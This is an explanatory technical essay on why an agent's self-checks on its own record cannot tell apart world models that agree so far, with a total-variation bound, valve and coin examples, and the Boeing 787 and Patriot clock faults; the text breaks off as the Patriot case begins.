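# Why an agent's checks on its own past data can miss a wrong model of the world

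## How an agent checks its own model and asks for help

A learning agent is a program that acts on its surroundings, receives observations and rewards, and uses them to predict what its next action will do. Examples include a heating controller that tunes itself and a software assistant that writes and runs code. The agent relies on a model of the world, which may be wrong. To limit the damage, the agent can check the model against its own past data and call a human when the check fails. How well this works depends on which errors show up in the data before they do harm.

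### Credence within a hypothesis class

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) sets out the standard Bayesian picture in a very general form. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The environment is the rule, possibly random, that produces these from the agent's latest action and everything that came before. The sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far is the agent's history, or record. Because the rule may depend on the whole history, an environment can make something safe for its first ten thousand uses and dangerous afterwards.

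The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a hypothesis class, a set of candidate environments, and gives each candidate ν a prior weight w(ν), its initial credence. The weights add up to one. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the new weight, the posterior:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h)}$$

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in the record, given the actions the agent took. The sum in the denominator runs only over the class. An ordinary Bayesian agent then picks the actions with the highest expected reward under these weights.

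A small example shows the effect of this division. Suppose an agent watches a coin and has two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 90% of the time. The agent starts with credence one half in each. The coin actually lands heads 30% of the time, and ten flips give three heads and seven tails. That exact sequence has a probability of about 0.00035 under the 60% hypothesis and about 0.00000007 under the 90% hypothesis. The ratio is roughly 4,850 to one, so the agent now has 99.98% credence in the 60% hypothesis, even though the coin lands heads only half as often as it predicts. If both probabilities had been a thousand times smaller, the agent would have reached the same credence, because the posterior depends only on their ratio. The credences always sum to one across the agent's hypotheses, so high confidence in one hypothesis is no evidence that the set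 contains a good one.

If the true hypothesis, 30% heads, is in the class with a prior of one in a million, its credence rises to about 99.5% after a hundred flips, thirty of them heads. If its prior is zero, its credence stays at zero after any number of flips, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and zero times anything is zero. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) treats this as the central limitation of the idealised Bayesian agent, which can only come to know what it already partly believed.

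They also find that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is an inadequate fix. Someone would have to specify how probable the data are if none of the listed hypotheses holds. Even with that probability specified, the new hypothesis would generally shift the posterior a great deal, so it could not serve as a minor correction.

### When the truth is outside the class

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class and has a prior probability above zero. A model is misspecified when this assumption fails. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that game theorists call realizability a "grain of truth".

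Cohen and Hutter assume realizability and defend the assumption by the size of the class they have in mind. It can contain every random process that a computer program could approximate in a certain technical sense, and few people expect the world to fall outside that. But with a class this large, there is no guarantee that the posterior can be computed. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an exact model of it, let alone a large collection of exact models. Together, these positions imply that a class broad enough to make realizability safe to assume is too broad to run. Anyone who builds a working agent has to use a narrower class and should expect misspecification.

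Gelman and Shalizi explain that when none of the agent's hypotheses is true, Bayes' rule still, under fairly mild conditions, concentrates credence on those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence rate from the truth. That rate is the average, per observation, of the log ratio of the data's probability under the true environment to its probability under the hypothesis. So the agent settles on the least bad hypothesis in its class, as it did with the coin. If several hypotheses tie, credence can keep shifting between them forever.

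Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian agent's prediction loss is bounded even without realizability. Its total loss, measured in logarithms of probability, exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. In the coin case, the agent's loss never exceeds that of the 60% hypothesis by more than one bit, however many flips it sees. But this bound compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, not with the truth. The agent's probabilities may still be uncalibrated (events to which it gives 90% may happen half the time), and its estimates of hidden causes may be poor.

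The agent cannot detect any of this from its own credences. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a Bayesian agent assigns probability one to its posterior converging on the truth. Gelman and Shalizi observe that an agent whose set of models leaves out the true one still applies this theorem, and assigns probability zero to the data on which its posterior would fail to converge.

Roboticists have met this problem in practice. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a household robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it down, wanting the cup nearer to the table. None of the robot's hypotheses about what people want includes distance to the table. Even a robot that carefully tracks its uncertainty will treat the push as evidence about which of its hypotheses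 is right, and will learn something false. Bobu and colleagues had their robot also estimate how well any of its hypotheses explained the push, and learn less when none explained it well. They acknowledge that this can fail when a person wants something outside the robot's hypotheses that those hypotheses can still explain fairly well. The robot then mistakes misspecification for a bit of noise.

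### Three kinds of self-check

Their extra quantity is a self-check, a procedure that takes the agent's own record and returns either "model acceptable" or "alarm". Three kinds are common, and all use more than the posterior.

Posterior predictive checks compare simulated data with real data. The agent draws a hypothesis according to its current credences, uses it to simulate a record of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. It then checks whether the real record is typical of the simulated ones on some chosen measure, such as the number of heads in a series of coin flips. In the coin example, a hundred simulated flips contain about sixty heads, give or take about five, but the real hundred contain thirty. The check therefore detects a mismatch, even though the agent's posterior for its leading hypothesis was 99.98%.

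A check can miss a wrong model because it compares the model with the data only in "some chosen respect". If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the hypothesis that it is fair will pass a check on the number of heads, but would fail a check on the longest run of heads. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) gives no general method for choosing checks, but advises looking for ones that would probably fail if the model gave misleading answers to the questions that matter. Gelman and Shalizi similarly argue that how strongly a pass supports a model depends on how easily a false model would also have passed. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) states that a pass is not sufficient validation.

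An agent can also score its model's predictions as they are made. Before each observation, the model states a probability for every possible outcome. Afterwards, the agent adds to the score the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so an outcome given a low probability raises the score a lot. On the real coin, the 60% hypothesis averages about 1.15 bits per flip, against the 0.97 bits expected if it were true, and over a few hundred flips that gap becomes hard to miss. The statistician Philip Dawid based an approach to probability on this kind of scoring and called it prequential. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* distinguishes the approach by two features: each outcome is predicted exactly once, and later data never help to predict earlier data. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) recommends it as a way to take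 account of model bias, which Bayesian reasoning cannot detect from the inside.

The remaining check is the usual one for neural networks, where no one can sum over a class explicitly. Engineers train several copies of a network on the same data, from different random starting points and with the examples in different orders, and measure how much their predictions differ. Wide disagreement on an input suggests that the data did not determine the answer there. The check works only to the extent that the copies learn different solutions. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), copies that converge on nearly the same solution produce a narrow band of uncertainty even if that solution is wrong.

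Copies of a model can agree with each other even when they are wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found copies that had different internal weights but computed almost the same function, and they kept agreeing on unfamiliar inputs where their errors grew. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robot's learned world model. Even with fully independent copies, the band that should have held the true outcome about 68% of the time held it 15% of the time at a hundred steps ahead. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows in theory that if training drives every copy to the same predictor, their disagreement vanishes however much remains unknown, which makes such agreement less surprising.

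Each of these checks relies on the record. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) reports that Dawid made this a principle, holding that a forecaster's quality should depend solely on how well the forecasts match the actual observations, not on outcomes that could have occurred but did not. A designer also chooses the test statistic and the threshold, but fixes them in advance. A random number generator supplies the simulated draws or the networks' starting points, but the random numbers carry no information about the environment. The same check applied to the same record therefore has the same chance of raising an alarm, whatever environment produced the record.

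### Deference to a mentor

An alarm is useful only if the agent responds to it. In much of the safety literature, the agent responds by deferring to a mentor, who acts in its place. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a human or a policy that people already know to be safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) deliberately avoids the word "expert" because its results do not require the mentor to be anywhere near optimal.

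An agent should not defer all the time, mostly because its mentor has other things to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who oversees several agents, is available only now and then, and can answer at most one question per period. Each question carries one penalty for the interruption and another for the answer, and the penalty for tasks waiting in the queue grows with every period. A needless question from one agent delays a necessary one from another. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each agent separately can be optimal.

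An agent that knew when its model was wrong could ask its mentor for help only then, so it would ask rarely and always for good reason. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proposed an early version of this self-diagnosis in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. Their robot falls back on obeying orders when it detects a gap in its model of a person's preferences. Deployed systems already ask questions without being prompted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than humans interrupt it.

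However, an agent that can ask for help may not ask at the right moment. In Wang and colleagues' model, every agent knows from the start which piece of information it lacks, such as an unwritten delivery deadline, whereas an agent with a misspecified model does not know what it is missing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents built on language models could rate their own reliability over runs of up to fifty steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Even good average accuracy would not be enough for an agent that relies on self-diagnosis to decide when to defer, because it must alert its mentor before the harmful action, while the mentor can still intervene.

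### The valve

Suppose a controller in a chemical plant has opened and closed a valve 10,000 times, and the valve has never leaked. An operator is on call and can take over any cycle. If each call takes a minute, a controller that called every time would have used about 167 hours of the operator's time on a valve that never leaked.

Three worlds could have produced this record. In the never-fail world, the valve seals on every cycle. In the fixed-count world, it seals for a fixed number of cycles above 10,000, say 12,000, and fails on the next one, as a part that wears out on schedule might. In the small-chance world, every cycle has the same small probability of failure, say one in a million, independent of the other cycles.

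Suppose the controller considers only two hypotheses, with equal priors: the valve never fails, or it fails once in a hundred cycles on average. This leaves out both the fixed-count world and the small-chance world. After 10,000 clean cycles, the controller's credence in "never fails" is within 10⁻⁴³ of 1. Records simulated from the posterior show 10,000 clean cycles, just as the real record does. The total prediction loss is one bit, nearly all of it from the first few hundred cycles. Five neural networks trained on the same data would very likely all predict another clean cycle.

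So no alarm sounds, and the operator gets no call. That is the right result in the never-fail world, but in the fixed-count world, the controller will start cycle 12,001 without calling the operator if the next 2,000 cycles go the same way.

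## When no test can tell two environments apart

None of the valve controller's checks was faulty. After 10,000 clean cycles, the never-fail world and the fixed-count world have produced the same record, so no check that reads only this record can tell them apart. The proof takes a few lines, but it needs an exact definition of when two environments look alike.

### Degrees of equivalence

Two environments μ and ν are globally equivalent if μ(h) = ν(h) for every history h, of any length and with any actions. Suppose one valve has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every cycle. A second valve fails on a cycle that the factory drew at random before delivery, using the same probabilities as for the first valve's first failure. The two valves work differently inside, but nobody can learn which one is in the plant just by operating it.

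Armstrong (2018) proved a general version of this in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. He considers environments with a hidden state that changes, partly by chance, in response to the agent's actions. For any such environment and any number of steps, he constructs another that looks the same over those steps but has all its randomness in the starting state. An agent therefore can't tell from its record whether chance operates throughout or only at the start. This ignorance is harmless because rewards are part of the history, so any given policy earns the same average reward in two globally equivalent environments.

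Problems arise when two environments agree up to some turn and then differ. Armstrong calls two environments m-equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all histories up to turn m, under every policy. If each turn allows one cycle, the valve that never fails and the valve that fails on cycle 12,001 are 12,000-equivalent, so no way of operating them would reveal the difference before cycle 12,001.

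Whether two environments agree can also depend on the agent's policy. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, compare two environments only on the histories that the agent's policy can produce. They give the example of a freight planner who believes that lateness on a shipping lane carries over into the next period, and so avoids the lane for one period after each late delivery. The company's records contain many shipments on that lane, including many late ones, but none sent just after a late one. A model in which lateness persists and a model in which it doesn't will therefore agree on every shipment the planner sends. A shipment sent just after a late one would test the belief, but the planner never sends one because of that belief.

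For self-checks, the definition of equivalence needs to limit both time and policy, because the agent's record can contain only histories that its policy can produce in the steps taken so far. Two environments are observationally equivalent up to step m under a given policy if they give the same probability to every history of at most m steps that the policy can produce.

Environments can also be nearly equivalent, and total variation distance measures how nearly. Fix a policy and a number of steps. Let π(h) be the probability that the policy takes the actions in h, given the observations and rewards that came before each of them. Environment μ then produces the history h with probability P_μ(h) = π(h)μ(h), and the distance between two environments is

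$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\mu,P_\nu)=\max_A\,\bigl|P_\mu(A)-P_\nu(A)\bigr|$$

where A ranges over all sets of histories of that length. The distance is zero exactly when the environments are observationally equivalent, and one when no history is possible in both. For ten flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and ten flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, it is about 0.68. The never-fail valve and the small-chance valve are a small distance apart, but not zero.

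### The bound and its proof

A self-check takes a history and returns an alarm with some probability, φ(h). If the check uses no random numbers, φ(h) is always 0 or 1. Let ν be an environment that the agent's model describes correctly, and let μ be a different environment, in which the model is wrong. The check's alarm rate in each environment is the average of φ(h) over the histories which that environment produces. The difference between the two rates is

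$$\sum_h \varphi(h)\,\bigl[P_\mu(h)-P_\nu(h)\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_{h\in A}\bigl[P_\mu(h)-P_\nu(h)\bigr]\;=\;P_\mu(A)-P_\nu(A)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_\mu,P_\nu)$$

where A is now the set of histories that are more probable under μ than under ν. The first inequality holds because each history outside A contributes zero or less, and because φ(h) is never more than 1. Swapping μ and ν gives the same limit in the other direction. So no self-check can have alarm rates in two environments that differ by more than the total variation distance between them.

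A check can go wrong in two ways. It can raise an alarm in ν, where the model is right (a false alarm), or stay silent in μ, where the model is wrong (a miss). The miss rate is one minus the alarm rate in μ, so

$$\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P_\mu,P_\nu)$$

Suppose an agent models a coin as landing heads 60% of the time, and the only alternative is 30%. With ten flips, the best check raises an alarm at four heads or fewer. It gives a false alarm 17% of the time when the model is right and misses the error 15% of the time when the model is wrong. No check can get the sum of these two rates below about 32%. With a hundred flips, the best check gets the sum down to about 0.2%. More flips help here because the records that the two coins are likely to produce overlap less.

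When the distance is zero, the check raises an alarm equally often in both environments, so its two error rates add up to one. If it gives false alarms 5% of the time, it misses the wrong model 95% of the time. A longer record doesn't help as long as the two environments remain observationally equivalent.

### Computing power, randomness and introspection

The proof places no restriction on φ, which could be a simple count, a century-long simulation or a function that no computer could evaluate. Extra computing power does help an agent that uses its record badly. For example, a check that looks only at the first of the ten flips, and raises an alarm on tails, has a 40% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate. Counting all ten flips reduces the sum of the two rates from 70% to 32%, the lowest that any analysis of ten flips can achieve.

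The bound also holds if the agent runs a check after every step instead of once at the end, because whether an alarm has gone off by step m still depends only on the history up to step m.

A designer can trade misses for false alarms by adding randomness to a check, but can't reduce both below what the bound allows. For example, an agent that ignores its record and raises an alarm whenever a fair coin lands heads has a false-alarm rate of 50% and a miss rate of 50%.

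If no test on an agent's record can tell two environments apart, the agent can't do so by looking for signs of doubt in its credences, the activations inside its neural network or its written reasoning. It computed all of these from that record, using a program fixed in advance and random numbers. By the data-processing inequality, as Luccioli (2025) puts it in *Information theory in Lean*, a talk about writing such results as computer-checked proofs, processing the data that two sources produce can't make the sources easier to tell apart.

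Mahran (2026) proves a related result about single inputs in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If an agent perceives two situations as the same, any report it makes about itself will be the same in both, so it cannot discover from those percepts what it fails to perceive.

Introspection can add information if the environment affects the agent in a way the record leaves out. For example, the controller's chip might run hotter when the valve's motor strains against a worn seal. The chip's temperature is then an observation, and the distance between the two worlds has to account for it. Similarly, if an agent's weights depend on training data that would have looked different in the other world, the record used to calculate the distance should include those data.

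### When the true environment is outside the class

Suppose the true environment μ is not in the agent's hypothesis class, but some member ν of the class is observationally equivalent to μ up to now. The self-check then passes this wrong class exactly as often as it would if ν were the true environment and the class were right.

A designer will usually want a check that rarely gives false alarms, say at most 5% of the time whichever member of the class is true. If some member perfectly matches the truth on the agent's data, such a check detects that the class is wrong at most 5% of the time. If the closest member is at a total variation distance of 0.02 from the truth, the limit rises to 7%.

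Some checks guarantee only that the false-alarm rate averages 5% over the agent's prior. A member with a prior weight of one half could then have a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, if the check never raises a false alarm in the other members. The valve controller gave "never fails" a weight of one half, so under this guarantee its check would raise an alarm in the fixed-count world at most 10% of the time before the valve fails.

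The class can also match the truth when no single member does. For example, a class might contain every fixed-count valve (one that fails on cycle 1, one that fails on cycle 2 and so on) but not the small-chance valve. The small-chance valve produces records with the same probabilities as a valve whose fatal cycle the factory drew at random, so its alarm rate is a weighted average of the fixed-count valves' alarm rates. If the check gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for each fixed-count valve, it raises an alarm at most 5% of the time for the small-chance valve too.

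Self-checks still catch many wrong classes. They work when every member of the class, and every weighted average of members, predicts a clearly different record from the one the world produces, as with the two-hypothesis class for the coin. The valve controller would also have detected a valve failure on cycle 4,000, but only after it happened.

The bound also allows a check with no misses. A check that always raises an alarm never misses anything, but its false-alarm rate is 100%, so the two rates still add up to one. The controller would call the operator on every cycle, which would take the 167 hours of work that the check was supposed to save. A check that raises an alarm on a random tenth of cycles would save 150 of those hours, but the operator would have only a one-in-ten chance of being present when the valve fails, the same as on any other cycle.

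### Odds that never move

The same reasoning applies to an agent's credences, even when the true environment is in the class. Murjani and Patel prove that if two environments are observationally equivalent under the agent's policy, the odds between them stay at the prior odds forever. In symbols, for any history h that the policy can produce,

$$\frac{w(\mu)\,\mu(h)}{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}=\frac{w(\mu)}{w(\nu)}$$

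The result follows because equivalence means that μ(h) = ν(h), so the common factor cancels from the odds. This factor is nonzero for any history that can occur in either environment, so the cancellation is valid. The odds stay fixed at every sample size if the environments are always equivalent, and up to step m if they are equivalent only up to step m.

Murjani and Patel add that an agent can't tell from a single run whether its odds are frozen or it is learning slowly. If its odds have stayed at 3 to 1 after a thousand steps, it might need more data of the same kind, or it might be collecting data that will never settle the question.

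Odds that the data can't change are a different problem from a zero prior on the true model. In simulations by Murjani and Patel, a learner with a zero prior recovered once they gave every model some positive weight, however small. That remedy works only if the data separate the true model from the others. Under observational equivalence, the true model can have substantial prior weight and still gain nothing on its rival. Even if a larger class includes the true model, the agent can't use its data to choose between the two, and only something else, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, can favour one of them.

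Their main example is a small maze shaped like a T. The agent has two actions, "wait" and "run". Waiting shows it either "left" or "right", with equal probability. Running takes it down a corridor to the far end, where it sees "left" or "right" again. The agent has two models of what it will see there:

- In the cue model, the far end always shows the same thing as the agent's very first observation.
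- In the blind model, the far end shows "left" or "right" at random.

Suppose the agent's policy is always to wait. After n steps, its record is a string of n lefts and rights. Both models give every such string a probability of (1/2)^n, so the record never changes the agent's odds between them. If the agent started at 9 to 1 for the blind model, it is still at 9 to 1 after a million steps.

This agent can visit every state in the cue model and still have no evidence about whether the cue matters. The model has only three internal states: the start, "the first observation was left" and "the first observation was right". After its first step, the waiting agent is in one of the last two, each with probability one half, so over a few repetitions it will almost certainly have been in all three. A developer who measured how many of the environment's states the data covered would report full coverage,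 but the data would still lack the combination of state and action needed to test the cue, which is running after having seen it.

### Data that would help

The limit depends only on the distance between the two distributions, so the general remedy is to collect data whose distribution differs between the two worlds. More of the same data helps only if that distance is already above zero.

In the maze, the agent could wait once and then run. If its first observation was "left", the cue model predicts that the run will certainly show "left", while the blind model gives "left" a probability of one half. The distance between the two models is now one half instead of zero. A run that shows "right" refutes the cue model, and one that shows "left" doubles the odds in its favour. Ten runs after the first observation bring the distance to 0.999. An agent whose model is the cue model can raise an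 alarm whenever a run disagrees with the first observation. This check never gives a false alarm, and with ten runs it misses a blind maze about once in a thousand times.

Murjani and Patel provide an algorithm, called PEC, that finds such experiments for environments with a finite number of internal states. Given two models and a policy, PEC runs both models on the same actions and observations and lists every pair of internal states that the policy can reach. For each pair, it checks whether the models predict different observations for any action the policy might take. If their predictions never differ, the models are equivalent under that policy for any length of time. Otherwise, PEC returns the pair of states and the action, which together describe the missing experiment. In the maze, once the policy is allowed to take the action "run", PEC returns that action at the point where the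 cue model remembers a left cue. On 3,700 pairs of models, PEC's results matched a brute-force comparison of histories up to a fixed length.

An agent that tries actions at random may not find the missing experiment. Murjani and Patel built a series of corridors in which the only informative action comes at the far end. When the agent must get eight steps right, a random policy succeeds about once in 256 attempts. Over five attempts, the designed experiment produced evidence of about 1,000 to 1 for the true model on average, while random exploration produced barely more than 1 to 1. Searching one step at a time can also fail. In another of their test environments, the informative experiment is two different actions in a particular order, and neither action is informative on its own. A planner that always picked the next action that looked most informative never found the sequence.

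The algorithm requires someone to name both models, which is a serious limitation for misspecified agents. An agent whose class leaves out the true environment can compare the members of its class with each other, but it can't look for an experiment that separates them from an environment it has never considered. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether data identify the right model within a class that nobody has listed explicitly.

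Even if someone names the right pair of environments, the experiment that would distinguish them may be unacceptable. For the never-fail valve and the valve that fails on cycle 12,001, PEC would recommend running the valve 12,001 times, which risks the accident the plant wants to avoid. Better data would have to come from outside the controller's record. An engineer could measure the wear on the seal, or ask a plant that has run the same part for longer. Either would help if the results are likely to differ between the two environments.

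Two records together can sometimes distinguish environments that neither record could alone. Armstrong describes environments in which an agent chooses between two actions once, and each action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. In one version, each action's outcome is drawn separately. In the other, a single hidden draw determines both, so if one action would lead to its first outcome, so would the other. An agent that can act only once gets the same distribution of records in both versions. But if two agents share the same random draws, choose different actions and compare their records, their outcomes always match in the second version and match only half the time in the first. The distance between the two versions therefore rises from zero to one half. Armstrong calls environments counterfactually equivalent if even agents who share random draws in this way could not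 tell them apart.

### Showing that a model is good enough

So far the check has looked for evidence that a model is wrong, and a pass has meant only that it found none. A safety engineer might prefer to reverse the burden of proof, so that the model passes only if the data show that its errors are small. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. (The name has nothing to do with equivalent environments.)

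*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) examines such tests in medicine and similar fields. An observational study compares people who happened to receive a treatment with people who didn't. It is often large but can be biased, because the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. A randomised trial avoids this bias but is usually small. Researchers want to use the trial to certify that the bias in the observational study stays within some tolerance for every type of patient.

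A test's level is the highest rate at which it certifies a study it shouldn't, and its power is the rate at which it certifies a study it should. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no test of this kind can have more power than its level. If a test wrongly certifies bad studies at most 5% of the time, it also certifies good studies at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and certifying studies at random 5% of the time.

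The proof compares two studies. The first is any study whose bias is within the tolerance for everyone. The second is almost the same but has a large bias for a very narrow range of patients. The test may certify the second study at most 5% of the time. By the bound above, its rate of certifying the first is at most 5% plus the total variation distance between the two data distributions. Narrowing the range of patients brings that distance arbitrarily close to zero, so the rate for the first study can't be above 5% either. This holds for any fixed amount of data, and for tests that use random numbers.

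Fawkes and colleagues show that a trial can expose some biased studies, because some biases produce data clearly different from anything an acceptable study would produce. But for any sample size, there are other biased studies that a test will flag hardly more often than it flags acceptable ones.

They get past the impossibility result by assuming that the bias varies smoothly, meaning that it is similar for similar patients. This rules out the narrow spikes, so the trial data can be used to limit how large the bias could be for any patient. In a simulation designed to satisfy the assumption, with ten patient characteristics and 1,000 trial participants, their 95% intervals contained the true effect about 79% of the time. The trial data can't confirm the smoothness assumption, because a narrow enough spike would have left the data almost unchanged.

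## Environments that diverge only later

The studies whose errors Fawkes and colleagues' tests missed were accurate for almost everyone but badly wrong for a narrow range of patients. Similarly, a model of the world can predict every step correctly up to some point in time and be wrong after that. One example is a model that doesn't predict the valve's failure on cycle 12,001, and a simple method can produce any number of others.

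### Splicing two environments

Take any environment ν that fits the agent's record, and choose a step m that the agent has not yet passed. Then take any other environment ρ. The spliced environment μ follows ν for the first m steps and ρ from then on. If h_m stands for the first m steps of a history h, then

$$\mu(h)=\begin{cases}\nu(h) & \text{if } h \text{ has at most } m \text{ steps}\\[4pt] \nu(h_m)\,\rho(h\mid h_m) & \text{if } h \text{ is longer}\end{cases}$$

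where ρ(h | h_m) is the probability that ρ gives to the later observations and rewards, given the first m steps and the agent's later actions.

The two environments agree on every history of at most m steps, so they are m-equivalent in Armstrong's sense.

Each choice of m, and of what happens afterwards, gives a different environment. After 10,000 clean cycles, the valve might fail on cycle 12,001, 12,002, or 3,000,000. It might then leak on every cycle, leak on every other cycle, or open when the controller tells it to close. Waiting rules out only the environments that would already have diverged, and infinitely many always remain.

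The total variation distance between μ and ν can jump from zero to one in a single step, as it does for the valve on cycle 12,001. A self-check that cannot distinguish μ from ν before that cycle can therefore distinguish them perfectly afterward, but by then the valve has failed.

A switch can also depend on an event instead of a step number, such as the first time the pressure in the pipe passes some level. Until that event, μ and ν give the same probability to everything, including the event itself, so the distance between them is at most the probability that the event has happened by now. If the agent's policy never lets the pressure pass that level, the two environments stay observationally equivalent.

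The philosopher Nelson Goodman constructed his colour word "grue" in the same way. It applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise. A learner might reasonably give such contrived-looking hypotheses little prior weight, but it can't refute them using its past data.

### Laplace's rule on both sides of a switch

A simple learner shows what happens to confidence around a switch. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, considered trials that each succeed with the same unknown probability, independently of one another. If every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand, then after s successes in n trials the next trial succeeds with probability

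$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, it puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/1002.

Dropping points at random on a line shows where that number comes from. The first point marks the unknown success probability. Each later point is a trial, which succeeds if the point lands to the left of the first. After 1,000 successes, the first point is the rightmost of 1,001 points, which divide the line into 1,002 gaps. Since all the points fell at random, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. The trial fails only if it lands in the gap to the right of the first point.

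The predicted chance of failure is about 8.3% after ten successes, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. It falls with every success, so it is lowest just before the first failure. If the world switches to permanent failure after 1,000 successes, the learner is most confident of success on trial 1,001, which is certain to fail, and it would be even more confident if the switch came later.

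After the switch, the learner's estimate changes slowly. With 1,000 successes followed by k failures, it puts the chance of another failure at (k + 1)/(k + 1002). That is about 1.1% after ten failures and 9.2% after a hundred. It takes 1,000 failures to reach even odds and 9,008 to reach 90%. The rule uses only the totals, so a success from long ago counts as much as a failure on the last trial.

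Suppose the valve controller uses this rule and calls the operator whenever the predicted chance of failure is above one in a thousand. It calls on each of the first 998 cycles and then stops. In the fixed-count world, its predicted chance of failure on cycle 12,001 is 1 in 12,002, so it doesn't call. If the valve leaks on every cycle from then on, twelve leaks occur before the estimate is high enough for the controller to call again.

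A self-check would react much sooner than that. Under the learner's own model, two failures straight after 1,000 successes have about a one in 500,000 chance, so almost any check on the predictions would raise an alarm by the second failure. On the scoring described earlier, the learner's total penalty for the thousand successes is just under 10 bits, and the first failure alone adds nearly 10 more. But this kind of check needs at least one failure, so it is adequate for a valve that drips but too late for one whose first failure destroys the plant.

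If the learner's class had added hypotheses for a permanent switch at every possible time, the learner could recognise the switch after a failure or two and recover. It still couldn't predict the switch from its past data, because a record without failures eliminates the switch times that have passed and leaves the relative prior odds of the others unchanged. Convergence theorems are consistent with this, because they guarantee accurate predictions only in the long run and allow errors along the way.

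### A world that keeps switching

Suppose a coin's flips come in runs, each twice as long as the one before: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The learner again uses Laplace's rule, which assumes that the coin has a fixed bias.

After five runs, the learner has seen 21 heads and 10 tails, and it gives heads a probability of exactly two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. The learner needs 11 of them to get back to even odds, and by the end of the run it gives tails a probability of nearly two thirds, just as a run of 64 heads begins. Its predictions swing between about one third and two thirds forever. More data never stops the swings, because no fixed bias describes the coin.

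A self-check can catch the error quickly by counting the runs. If the coin had a fixed bias, every arrangement of the same heads and tails would be equally probable. After four runs, the record holds 5 heads and 10 tails. Of their 3,003 possible orders, only 87, or 2.9%, have four runs or fewer, so a check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm after 15 flips. After five runs, the probability of so few runs is about 1 in 16,000, which is low enough to raise an alarm even if the agent repeats the check after every flip and sets a stricter threshold to allow for that. The calculation is the same for every bias, so the check rejects the learner's whole class at once.

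Counting runs doesn't help a learner predict a single permanent switch, because there is no earlier switch to learn from. A thousand successes in a row before the switch form one run, just as they would with a reliable device. A learner can detect the doubling coin because the coin switches several times early on, while the runs are short and the learner can still act on what it finds.

### The Boeing 787's counter

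The Boeing 787 had a silent fault of this kind. Four control units manage the generators on its engines. In an order published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a software counter in each unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into failsafe mode. If a crew had powered up all four units at the same time, all four would enter failsafe mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, regardless of the phase of flight.

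The order does not give the counter's size, but 248 days fits a very common design. A signed 32-bit integer can't hold a number as large as 2³¹. If the counter goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it reaches that number after

$$\frac{2^{31}}{100\times 60\times 60\times 24}=\frac{2{,}147{,}483{,}648}{8{,}640{,}000}\approx 248.55\ \text{days}$$

On day 247, an aircraft with this counter would have had the same record of working generators as one with a larger counter. A learner watching the power supply would have been more confident in it than on any earlier day. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, not in the records of aircraft in service.

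The FAA ordered operators to shut off the electrical power at least once every 120 days, at an estimated cost of one hour's work, or $85, each time. This remedy did not depend on anyone noticing trouble in flight either. Shutting off the power on this schedule restarts the count long before it can overflow, so the aircraft never reaches the point where the faulty counter and a sound one behave differently. The order was a stopgap, and FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced it with a requirement to install new software.

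### The Patriot battery's clock

Other faults build up gradually and leave evidence as they do. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, traces the failure to the system's clock.

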